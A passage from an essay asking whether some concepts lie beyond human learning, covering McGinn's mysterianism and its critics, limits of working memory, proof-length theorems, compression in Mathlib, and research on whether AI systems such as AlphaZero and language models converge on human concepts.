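The conjecture would explain why physicists have made progress on questions that once seemed hopeless while philosophers still argue about free will. But physics includes systems whose states do not reduce to the states of their parts. Two particles that each give 0 or 1 when measured can be in a joint state with amplitude 1/√2 for the result 00, 1/√2 for 11, and zero for 01 and 10. The square of an amplitude is the probability of that result. If each particle had a separate state, with amplitudes a and b for the first and c and d for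 the second, the four joint amplitudes would be ac, ad, bc and bd. For ad to be zero, a or d must be zero. But then ac or bd would also be zero, and both should be 1/√2. So the pair has a state although neither particle has one of its own.

Physicists call such particles entangled and have no trouble calculating with them. McGinn could answer that the calculation still combines elements (the four possible results) under laws. That is true, but if the elements need not be parts of the thing being described, it is hard to say in advance what could not fit this form. A future theory of consciousness might fit it in the same indirect way.

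McGinn allows that some minds might be able to grasp P. He calls a problem *relatively* closed if some minds could solve it and others could not, and *absolutely* closed if no possible mind could solve it. Arithmetic is only relatively closed, because people can do it and armadillos cannot. He suggests that to solve the problem of consciousness, a mind would have to think about brains and experiences without relying on perception or introspection, somewhat as people think about numbers. Such a mind might find the answer easily, but he would not be surprised if the problem were absolutely closed.

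McGinn's position is commonly called "mysterianism". His later summary, *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), repeats that what a mind finds intelligible depends on its endowment and that no part of reality is unintelligible outright. In July 2026 a reader of his website argued that it would be extravagant to expect the problems that puzzle people to puzzle every rational species. In the comments below *Letter from Robert K* (2026), McGinn agreed that mysterianism was the least implausible explanation.

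If McGinn is right, an AI system would need different ways of forming concepts, not just greater speed or memory. A system that learned about experience only from what people have written might well face the same obstacle. His argument also gives little reason to expect closed concepts in mathematics. He treats mathematical concepts as free of the restrictions he finds in perception and introspection. Mathematicians also constantly build new objects out of old ones by explicit rules, which is what CALM describes. Chomsky's and Fodor's more general arguments could still apply to mathematics.

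### The monkey and the electron

All four philosophers rely to some extent on a comparison with other animals. A monkey cannot acquire the concept of an electron. Monkey and human brains both evolved, with strengths and weaknesses that suited each species' way of life. It would therefore be remarkable if every other species had limits on the concepts it could acquire and humans had none.

The argument is an analogy, which Demircioglu compares to Thomas Reid's case for life on other planets. Reid pointed out that these planets, like the earth, receive sunlight and in some cases have moons. Such similarities can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously without showing that it is true, and how much they support it depends largely on whether they are relevant.

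Dennett thinks the comparison fails because the monkey doesn't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers. It "isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People do understand questions about consciousness, and McGinn explains those questions well. Dennett wants an actual example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand its answer.

McGinn's paper describes an imaginary creature whose mind fits David Hume's theory that all ideas are copies of impressions, so it can think only about what it can perceive. It could notice that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of invisible molecules hitting the walls. The case is coherent, but it doesn't satisfy Dennett, who asked for a real creature. Children often ask questions whose answers they cannot yet understand, but they usually come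 to understand them later. McGinn's other examples are the blind person and the bat, and Dennett objects that McGinn only assumes that people could never understand these experiences.

Dennett also argues from language. Chomsky and Fodor say that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, so Dennett asks why people couldn't understand the sentences that best state the solution to the problem of free will. In a later version, which Demircioglu quotes, Dennett imagines a library of all possible books, one of which must be the best account of free will in under five hundred pages of short English sentences.

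There must indeed be a best such book, but it may not be good enough. If the solution requires a concept that English speakers cannot acquire, the book can introduce a word for it and use the word in short, grammatical sentences, but readers will still not understand them. They will be like someone who can follow the grammar of "every group has an identity" but doesn't know what a group is. That person can learn by taking a course in algebra, and Dennett's argument assumes that some course would work for every concept.

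### Kriegel's stronger objection

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel goes further than Dennett. In a 2003 paper, he says that understanding a question is "necessarily coupled with understanding its possible answers." If so, people must be able to understand the solution to any problem they can formulate. Kriegel considers this a conceptual truth, not a discovery about human brains.

The coupling between understanding a question and understanding its answer holds for questions that contain their possible answers. Someone who understands the question whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes understands both "yes" and "no", even though a proof may be hard to find. But someone can understand a "how" or "why" question without having the concepts needed for its answer. Nineteenth-century physicists understood the question of why the sun stays hot, and proposed that it was slowly contracting.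 They could not have proposed nuclear fusion, because nobody yet had the concept of an atomic nucleus. Kriegel could reply that they were able to learn that concept, but then the coupling holds only if people can learn every concept that an answer requires, which McGinn denies.

Demircioglu points out that a person can understand a question while knowing very little about its subject. Someone can ask "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space-time'?" without knowing anything else about space-time. Similarly, a person can ask what rule a neural network uses to sort whole numbers, but being able to ask this is no evidence that the person could learn the rule.

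Demircioglu's main reply distinguishes two kinds of closure. Some animals may lack a concept because they lack language, as when a hippopotamus cannot think that it is Tuesday. In other cases, language makes no difference. Teaching a colour-blind animal to speak would not by itself give it the concept of how red looks. The animal's inability to ask questions does not explain why it lacks this concept, so the human ability to ask questions does not show that people are free of similar limits. A later paper, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, also rejects Kriegel's separate argument against McGinn's view of consciousness.

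With this distinction, the analogy still supports the claim that closure is possible. The distinction helps less with McGinn's own example, because, as Demircioglu admits, it is unclear which kind of closure would apply to P. It helps most with concepts of what an experience is like, which are not an obvious model for concepts that might appear in a proof.

Kriegel makes a more modest criticism that may be harder to answer. Vlerick and Boudry credit him with the point that if intuition is poor at understanding scientific answers, it may also be poor at framing the questions. They compare the problem of consciousness to asking how an eternal soul enters and leaves a body. Nobody will find a natural mechanism for that, because the question is about something that isn't real. Some of the problems on McGinn's list may likewise come from a mistaken concept people have rather than from one they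 lack.

### Why closure is hard to confirm

McGinn calls the long history of failure on consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive." A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an unfamiliar concept has a 90% chance of being learnable with ordinary study, a 9% chance of being hard, meaning learnable only with much greater effort, and a 1% chance of being closed to human minds. Suppose also that after a century of trying, people would still fail to learn one in ten concepts of the first kind and every hard or closed one. If everyone has failed after a century, the chance that the concept is closed rises from 1% to about 5%, and the chance that it is hard rises from 9% to about 47%. The concept is still nine times as likely to be hard as closed, and a second century of failure would not change that ratio.

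Closure was easy to prove for the artificial neuron because its whole structure was known, and so was the concept it could not learn. Nobody has a comparable description of how people form concepts, and people can't examine a concept that is closed to them. McGinn proposes that people form their concepts of brains and experiences through perception and introspection, but this is a philosophical conjecture and much less precise than the rule for the neuron.

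Even without a proof, people could gather some evidence about whether a particular concept is closed to humans. An AI system that had the concept could identify cases where it applies, and people could check the system's predictions. Teachers could then give some learners ten hours of instruction and others a thousand. If the second group did better on new cases, the concept would seem learnable but slow to learn. If both groups did no better than chance, the concept might be closed, but the lessons might also have been bad, or the learners might have needed more time.

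## The view that some concepts are too costly for people to learn

Humans might be unable to learn a concept in practice even if they could grasp it in principle. Learning it could take longer than a lifetime or require keeping too much in mind at once. This claim is weaker than McGinn's claim that some concepts are closed to human minds, and easier to test. Psychologists have measured some of the limits on human memory, and logicians have proved theorems about how long proofs become without the right intermediate steps.

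### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind and use at the same moment. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments on it in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) and concluded that adults can hold about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one. Few people can repeat the digits 149217891945 after a single glance, but someone who recognizes the years 1492, 1789 and 1945 has only three things to remember. Already knowing the dates lets that person remember more digits without having a larger working memory.

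Definitions in mathematics depend on chunks in the same way. An abelian group is a group in which the order of combining two elements makes no difference. Anyone who thinks of a group as a single thing can take this in at once. A beginner has to keep track of a set, an operation and several rules about the operation before getting to the new rule. Writing the rules down helps, but people rarely notice a connection between two facts if they have to look one of them up.

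Forming chunks takes practice. Asvin G. thinks people become fluent mainly by seeing many examples, and only partly by learning formal rules. A student of networks today uses the degree of a vertex without thinking about it, although Euler had to work the idea out. Herbert Simon and William Chase reported in 1973 that they knew of nobody who had become a chess grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense preparation.

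### What forty definitions can stand for

Let A₁ stand for xx, A₂ for A₁A₁, A₃ for A₂A₂, and so on. Each symbol stands for twice as many copies of x as the one before, so A₄₀ stands for 2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776 copies. Writing them out at one a second would take about 35,000 years, but a person can learn the forty definitions in a few minutes.

Lemmas, the intermediate results proved on the way to a theorem, can shorten proofs in the same way. Suppose we know only that 0 has a property P, and that whenever a number has P, the next number has it too. Proving that 2⁴⁰ has P by applying the second fact repeatedly takes more than a trillion steps. We can instead prove first that adding 2 to a number with P gives another number with P. Using that lemma twice proves the same for adding 4, using the new lemma twice proves it for adding 8, and the fortieth lemma takes us from 0 to 2⁴⁰ in one step.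 *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) proves that, for a family of theorems much like this one, every proof without lemmas is longer than 2ⁿ. It also gives an algorithm that finds suitable lemmas in such a proof and reduces its length to a fixed multiple of n, plus a constant.

New concepts can save far more than this. Call a number k *strong* if adding 2ᵏ to any number with P gives another number with P. The number 0 is strong, because adding 2⁰ = 1 preserves P. If k is strong, so is k + 1, because adding 2ᵏ twice is the same as adding 2ᵏ⁺¹. So being strong obeys the same two rules as P, and we can repeat the trick. Call k *2-strong* if adding 2ᵏ to any strong number gives another strong number, and define 3-strong, 4-strong and 5-strong in the same way. Then:

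- 0 is 5-strong, so 1 is 4-strong;
- so 2 is 3-strong;
- so 4 is 2-strong;
- so 16 is strong;
- so 65,536 has P.

With a sixth definition, the same argument shows that 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ has P. That number has 19,729 digits, so a proof that went up one number at a time would need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that one can always remove the lemmas from a proof in ordinary logic. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov later showed that this can make a proof enormously longer. However tall a tower of exponentials one chooses, such as 2^(2^(2^s)), some proofs of length s grow by more than that when they lose their lemmas. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* points out that a cleverer way of removing the lemmas would not help, because no short proof without them exists. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof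 theory*, describes an example that George Boolos published in 1984, in which the proof takes a few pages with a handful of lemmas but would be too long to write down in the physical universe without them.

### Stronger assumptions and shorter proofs

Anyone who may use mathematical induction can skip these lemmas, because by induction the two facts about P immediately imply that every whole number has P. Induction is an additional assumption about numbers, and Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that stronger assumptions can greatly shorten proofs of theorems that people could prove without them. According to *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008), Gödel gave no proof. In 1973 Rohit Parikh proved a version for second-order arithmetic, which deals with both numbers and sets of numbers.

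In a related result, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved that if a consistent system T includes basic arithmetic and cannot prove a statement A, then adding A as an axiom shortens some proofs by more than any computable amount. With A as an axiom, "A or B" has a very short proof for any statement B. Suppose a computable formula told us how much longer the shortest proof could be without the axiom, whenever T has a proof at all. A computer could then check every proof in T up to that length and find out whether T proves "A or B". But T proves "A or B" exactly when T together with "not A" proves B, and no program can decide that for every B. So there is no such formula. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of this theorem.

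Stronger assumptions do not always shorten proofs significantly. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes a system of arithmetic whose proofs become dramatically shorter when it gains a certain form of induction. Also adding some assumptions about sets of numbers does not make the proofs significantly shorter still.

### Cost depends on the learner

These theorems are about the length of proofs, and nobody learns a concept by writing out everything it stands for. Someone who learns A₄₀ learns forty things, not a trillion. So how long a concept takes to learn depends mostly on how many of the concepts beneath it the learner still lacks. If a concept depends on 10,000 others and people learn one a week, a beginner needs about 190 years, but someone who already knows all but ten needs ten weeks.

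A concept that takes a long chain of definitions to reach may still be easy to learn in another way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) gives the sequence magma, semigroup, monoid, group, abelian group, integers. A magma is any set with a way of combining two elements. Each of the next four terms adds a condition, and the integers are a particular abelian group. But children learn to use integers by counting and by seeing temperatures below zero, years before anyone mentions a group.

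A definition can also be hard to learn because it has too many parts. Suppose a rule for sorting numbers has 500 conditions, none of them useful for anything else. A person could check the conditions one by one from a list, but would have no reason to practise any of them enough to turn it into a chunk, and so would probably never use the rule as a single idea. Mathematicians rarely give definitions like this, but a neural network has no obvious need to avoid them.

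### Human mathematics as the part that compresses

*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) uses the link between definitions and length to explain what human mathematics is. The group, which includes the Fields medalist Michael Freedman, argues that people find and value only the small part of formal mathematics that they can compress by building definitions, lemmas and theorems on top of one another.

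They compare two simple models. In the first, the objects are piles of counters, where only the number of each kind matters. Ordinary numbers are piles of ones. If people name the piles of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, they can build any number up to 999,999 with at most nine pieces of each size, including ones, or 54 pieces in all. Each additional name, along with nine more pieces, lets people reach numbers ten times as large.

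The objects in the second model are strings of letters, where order matters. An alphabet of two letters gives 2ʳ strings of length r, far too many for a modest number of names to cover. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of named strings of each length grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, the names save at most a constant factor, so with s pieces people can be sure of building every string only up to a length that is some fixed multiple of s.

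Order matters in a formal proof, which is one reason to expect the second model to fit human mathematics. To see which model fits better, Aksenov and colleagues examined Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, which then had about 464,000 entries. They replaced every reference in an entry with what it stood for, and repeated this until only basic terms remained. The typical expanded length roughly doubled with each layer of references, as it does for A₁ to A₄₀. Some entries had about 300 layers, and the longest expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. As people had written them, though, most entries were short, with a median of roughly 50 to 120 tokens at almost every depth. One entry about vector bundles used seven tokens to stand for 10⁴⁸ basic terms.

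These numbers fit the first model much better than the second. They are weaker evidence about what people can learn, because Mathlib's contributors deliberately split long proofs into short entries, and because we can't tell from a library of human mathematics what people have left out of it. The group also reports little compression when it counted only definitions as names, and not theorems and lemmas. So most of the compression seems to come from reusing results, which is not quite the same as having concepts.

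Individual proofs in Mathlib contain much less compression. Aryal measured how much a proof could shrink if its author proved each repeated piece once and reused it, and found that this could halve the length of only about 2% of proofs. About three quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib's proofs are used only once, so they organise a proof without shortening it. The two findings are compatible because a typical Mathlib proof stays short by relying on thousands of earlier results, much as an expert can follow a short explanation because of years of study.

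Formal mathematics also contains theorems with proofs that definitions probably could not shorten. One example is the statement that a particular logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables is false whatever values they take. There are about 10³⁰ combinations of values, and for typical formulas of this kind, specialists expect even the shortest proof to grow exponentially with the number of variables. If a machine proved such a theorem by checking every combination, it would have no concept that made the theorem clear, so people would not be missing one. This would not be a case of a concept too hard for people to learn, because such a concept has to be useful to whoever has it.

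### Machines with different economies

Venkatesh asks what would happen to mathematics if machines without these limits did much of it. He thinks people use concepts to save effort in thinking and to share their thoughts.

His example of the first is the Hilbert space, which lets mathematicians treat functions as points. The distance between two functions f and g is the square root of the integral of (f − g)². Suppose f and g are at most 1 apart, g and h are at most 1 apart, and f and h are exactly 2 apart. Then g must be halfway between f and h. Anyone who pictures three points in space can see this immediately, while proving it directly from the integrals takes some work. The concept saves effort partly because people already have good spatial intuition.

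For the second purpose, Venkatesh quotes the topologist Friedhelm Waldhausen, who apologised for the abstract language in one of his papers and then challenged readers to translate the worst proof into ordinary terms and try to explain it to someone else.

A computer may have no use for either kind of economy. In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson observed that people had traditionally kept each step of a proof simple enough to grasp "in a single intellectual act". He saw little reason to keep this restriction when a computer was doing the reasoning. His rule, called resolution, finds substitutions that make parts of two formulas match and draws the conclusion, all in one step. Robinson worked with the group at Argonne National Laboratory that later produced OTTER, the program that McCune used to show that a single equation defines a group:

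x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

The next line of OTTER's proof is

x · ((((y · y⁻¹) · (z · u)⁻¹) · (v · v⁻¹)) · (z · x))⁻¹ = u

and it follows from using the first equation twice. Write Y for ((y · y⁻¹) · (z · u)⁻¹) · (v · v⁻¹). In the first equation, replace x by v · v⁻¹, y by u, z by y and u by z, all at the same time. The result is

(v · v⁻¹) · (u · Y)⁻¹ = z.

Now return to the first equation and replace y by Y and z by v. This gives

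x · (Y · (((v · v⁻¹) · (u · Y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

By the previous result, (v · v⁻¹) · (u · Y)⁻¹ equals z, so the equation becomes x · (Y · (z · x))⁻¹ = u, which is the second line. A person can check this, but probably not without the letter Y, which turns a long expression into one chunk and which OTTER doesn't need. Venkatesh notes that people could break such proofs into smaller steps, but the proofs would then become unmanageably long.

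He also thinks that machines will compete with concepts, because both save people effort. In an appendix to one of his papers, he and his co-author developed an elaborate theory to decide whether a single sign was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says they would not have developed it if a machine could have found the sign. People might therefore stop developing some concepts because they no longer need them. Other concepts might change so that people can use them to communicate with machines.

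Venkatesh considers it possible that all this will rewrite the conceptual language of mathematics so completely that a mathematician of today and one of the near future would be "almost mutually unintelligible", at least without great effort. As a precedent, he describes how number theorists changed the functions they use. In the nineteenth century, Heinrich Weber worked with three functions, f, f₁ and f₂. Modern number theorists prefer a single function, j, because they can express all the others of a certain kind in terms of it. But Weber calculated by hand, and his functions have much simpler values. At √−11, the value of f is a solution of

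x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0,

while the value of j is a solution of

x³ − 1122662608x² + 270413882112x − 653249011576832 = 0.

The difference hardly matters to someone with a computer. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, used the relations between Weber's functions to solve a famous problem posed by Gauss. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death, when others had solved the problem in different ways and found that he had been essentially right. Weber's work contained some imprecise statements and Heegner was an outsider, but Venkatesh suspects that mathematicians also disregarded the proof because Weber's style had gone out of fashion.

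This shows that experts can miss a correct argument because it uses concepts they no longer favour. It doesn't show that those concepts took too much effort to learn, since a number theorist could learn Weber's functions if they wanted to. People also made the earlier rewritings for other people, and their students learned the new language from the start. The change was hardest for those who had spent years learning the old language. A machine's concepts would take future mathematicians too much effort to learn only if they did not suit human memory at all. McCune's axiom shows that a machine can work easily with a definition that suits no human, but the axiom defines an old concept.

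### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers have discussed the limits of human memory in mathematics since Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had until then expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning a person could read and check all of it. Nobody could check all of the four-colour proof, so mathematicians had to trust the computer, and Tymoczko concluded that this made their knowledge of the theorem partly experimental. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who accept results on the word of a genius called Simon, even when they cannot follow his reasoning, and asked how relying on a computer was any different.

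One difference is that people can inspect the program. The philosopher Paul Teller also replied in 1980 that an argument can be a proof even if people cannot survey it, although they need to survey it to know that it is correct.

The concepts in the four-colour proof are not especially difficult. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in this map. For each arrangement, they showed that one could replace it with something smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn that colouring into a four-colouring of the original. So no map needs five colours. A patient student can follow this argument but cannot check the nearly 1,500 arrangements by hand.

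A similar dispute followed Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which he announced in 1998 after working on it with Samuel Ferguson. Kepler had claimed in 1611 that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the usual pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with large computer calculations. Twelve referees studied it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then organised a team to write a formal proof, which they completed in 2014. This settled whether the proof was correct but did not make the calculations easier to understand.

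Human proofs can also be impossible for one person to survey. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes a mathematician as saying that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. Machines can make such proofs much more common. In Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao says that AI can lead to 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, possibly not even the people who wrote the prompts. He thinks a result succeeds when other people value it and want to use it in their own work, which is unlikely if nobody can explain the proof.

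### Long proofs often get shorter

The first version of a proof is an unreliable guide to its difficulty. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem with only 633 arrangements, although they still needed a computer. Machine proofs can often be simplified even more. Aryal compared Mathlib with a large library of proofs that OpenAI's systems had written, and found that 40% of the machine proofs would have been shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The machine proofs also achieved only 31% of the savings available from proving something once and reusing it, while Mathlib's proofs achieved 73%. Some of this difference came from automated tools that fill in routine steps, but without them the figures were still 55% and 86%. ProofOptimizer, a program that simplifies machine proofs,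 more than halves their length on competition problems.

So the length of a machine proof is poor evidence that it uses a concept that is hard for people to learn. But removing repetition is different from finding a good idea. Aryal's method counts two pieces of a proof as the same only if they are identical, while a mathematician's lemma usually covers many cases that differ. A Mathlib proof that a certain 8-by-8 matrix has determinant 1 takes 561,653 steps in full, and storing every repeated piece only once would still leave 8,156. A student who knows how to simplify a matrix by subtracting one row from another could do the calculation on a page.

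Some theorems have no short proof within a given system. Pavel Pudlák studied the statement that a system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Aksenov and colleagues explain that any proof of this statement within the same system needs at least about √k symbols. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, the statement fits on one line, but the proof needs at least about 10⁵⁰ symbols. A stronger system that can prove the first one consistent can prove the same statement briefly, because a consistent system has no proof of 0 = 1 of any length.

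When people shorten a proof by introducing new concepts, readers often have more to learn before they can follow it. A schoolchild can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but its known proof depends on a large theory of elliptic curves, which a specialist already knows and a student would have to learn from the beginning. If people manage to cut a 100,000-line machine proof to ten pages, it will also matter how many years of study a reader needs to understand those pages.

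## The view that AI and humans will arrive at the same concepts

Concepts that people cannot acquire, or can acquire only with great effort, would matter for AI only if machines came to rely on concepts that people do not have. Some researchers expect this to be rare, because they think only a few ways of summarising the world work well and any capable learner will find them.

### Natural abstractions

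The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out one version of this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He hypothesized that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. He also proposed that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

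His example is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy, the simplest model of a gas. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each. But every collision magnifies any uncertainty about a molecule's direction. If the uncertainty starts at a billionth of a degree and grows tenfold with each collision, it passes 90 degrees after eleven collisions, which takes a molecule of air a few billionths of a second. Collisions do not change the number of molecules N, the volume V or the total energy E, so only these three numbers remain useful to someone outside the box. They are enough to predict the pressure, which is 2E/3V for the simplest gases, and the temperature, which is proportional to E/N. A person or neural network that needs to know what the gas will do to its surroundings therefore has a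 good reason to track the temperature and hardly any reason to track single molecules.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which two learners can be sure of translating each other's concepts. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin in two batches of 10,000. Once we know the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. We can also estimate the bias from either batch alone to within about one percentage point, which we can treat as exact.

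Suppose another learner explains the tosses with an unfamiliar variable M that also has the first property. If the bias could still vary once we knew M, the first batch would reveal it and so help us predict the second, which contradicts the assumption. So M determines the bias. If either batch also reveals M, the same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the bias determines M. Each learner can then translate the other's variable. *Natural Latents* adds that this guarantees translation only in principle, since the learners must still work out which word goes with which variable.

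Even if this view is right, people may not have every natural concept, and some may be too large for them to hold in mind. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reply defending the hypothesis notes that a tribe on an equatorial island may never use the concept of snow. The same reply gives the DNA sequence that similar trees share as an example of a natural summary too large for a human brain. People can refer to this sequence and reason about it, but nobody can hold it in mind. After a detailed critique, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Wentworth also accepted that he had been too quick to assume that such summaries are always small.

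Other commenters doubt that there is one natural set of concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a third island off their route and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes doesn't exist. The navigators had just as much trouble understanding maps drawn from above. People can cross the same sea using either method, so navigating it doesn't require one particular set of concepts. But the anthropologists eventually worked out what the navigators meant, so in this case people could learn the unfamiliar concepts.

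### Measuring whether networks agree

Researchers have tried to measure convergence directly. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

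Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking which inputs each one treats as similar. They don't compare activations directly, because the seventeenth activation in one network has nothing to do with the seventeenth in the other. For every input, they list the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network, and take the fraction that appears on both lists. If a photograph of a spaniel has a poodle, a wolf and a cat as its nearest neighbours in one network, and a poodle, a cat and a sofa in the other, it scores 2/3. The average over all inputs is the networks' alignment. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model the captions.

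Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed better with vision models, but the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16 out of 1. If the test used 1,000 pictures and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. A score of 0.16 would then be far above chance, but more than eight neighbours in ten would still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference.

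They explain the trend partly by a simple model of the world as a series of events. For two events a and b, define

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. If each occurs one time in ten, chance alone would bring them together one time in a hundred. If they actually occur together one time in twenty, the PMI is log 5. A common way of training networks is to have them distinguish pairs of inputs that occurred close together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues show that under this training, the similarity between two inputs' activations approaches their PMI, apart from a constant. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the pictures and the sentences have the same PMIs, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same similarities.

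Colours fit this quite well. Arranging them by how often they occur near each other in photographs, or by how a language model represents their names, roughly reproduces the way people judge colours to be similar. Other subjects fit less well, because pictures and sentences rarely carry the same information. A picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no sentence conveys everything about a total eclipse. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the alignment, as they would expect if missing information were part of the problem.

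Work published in 2026 has weakened the case for this view. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* challenges the measurements, and some of the alignment may be due to chance. If researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best score, two networks with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 100 layers each give 10,000. The best of 10,000 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 100, so larger networks would seem more alike even if they were not. Shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures would show how much of a score is due to chance.

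*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a problem with similarity scores that better statistics would not solve. Suppose a network has an activation that is high for every cat in a set of photographs and also for a few foxes at dusk. The activation may represent cats and be wrong about the foxes, or it may correctly represent "cat or fox at dusk". Similarity scores are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine which concept the network has. The paper recommends examining how a network uses a representation in a task.

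Even critics who accept that the networks are aligned may reject the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the view that models of different kinds of data share a structure, but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. The networks could also agree because they have learned about the same small part of the world. People took the photographs and wrote the sentences in their training data, mostly about things of a size and speed that people notice.

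### Learning from text and from the same problems

There is an even more direct reason to expect language models to acquire human concepts. To predict the next word of a recipe or a proof, a model must track whatever led the writer to choose it, which often includes the writer's concepts. A language model is therefore likely to have the concept of a prime number. But this is poor evidence that a learner with no access to human writing would arrive at the same concept, just as a pupil who learns about primes at school has not discovered them independently.

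Independent discovery in mathematics is better evidence. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published very different definitions of what it means to compute something. Church's used rules for rewriting formulas, and Turing's used his machine with a tape, but Turing proved that they cover the same functions. This equivalence may suggest that Church and Turing discovered an existing concept.

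But the discoverers had similar brains and educations, and often worked on the same open problem. Mathematicians also sometimes choose between concepts that work equally well, as number theorists did when they gave up Weber's functions for j. A fairer test requires a nonhuman learner that has not read anything people wrote.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that became far stronger than any human chess player, comes close to being such a learner. It started with the rules and random settings, and improved by playing against itself, without training on any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in its neural network.

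They treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to each chess position. A simple one is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for scoring things like king safety and piece mobility. They also wrote 116 of their own, including forks and pins.

Each layer of the network computes 16,384 activations for a position. For every concept and layer, McGrath and colleagues trained a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activations. They penalised the probe for using many activations, so that it would have to find the concept in the network and not construct it from scratch. They then tested it on new positions. Their measure of success for concepts with a range of values was

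r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average),

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than the average. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board position and on random numbers in place of a concept.

The r² for Stockfish's overall score of a position was very low early in training, but after 64,000 of the million training steps it was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Many concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. A few concepts never appeared, and the probes did worst with concepts about pawns.

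The gaps in the match don't have to be signs of alien chess concepts, and some have a cause that any chess player can understand. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all twelve of those where it was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish calculates further when pieces are being exchanged, so its score does not have to account for a queen that is about to be taken, whereas AlphaZero searches differently and its network does have to account for it.

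So a learner can acquire human concepts without human examples, at least when it has the same task as people. Chess makes this easier, because its rules already include captures and checkmate, and people developed their other chess concepts to predict who will win, which AlphaZero's network also learned to do. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The largest limitation is that every probe began with a concept from a human list, so the method could not have found a concept that people lack. This is why researchers later searched for such concepts in a different way, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

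### What a language model can put into words

Much of a language model's computation may have nothing to do with the human words it has learned. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated which of its internal representations a model can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

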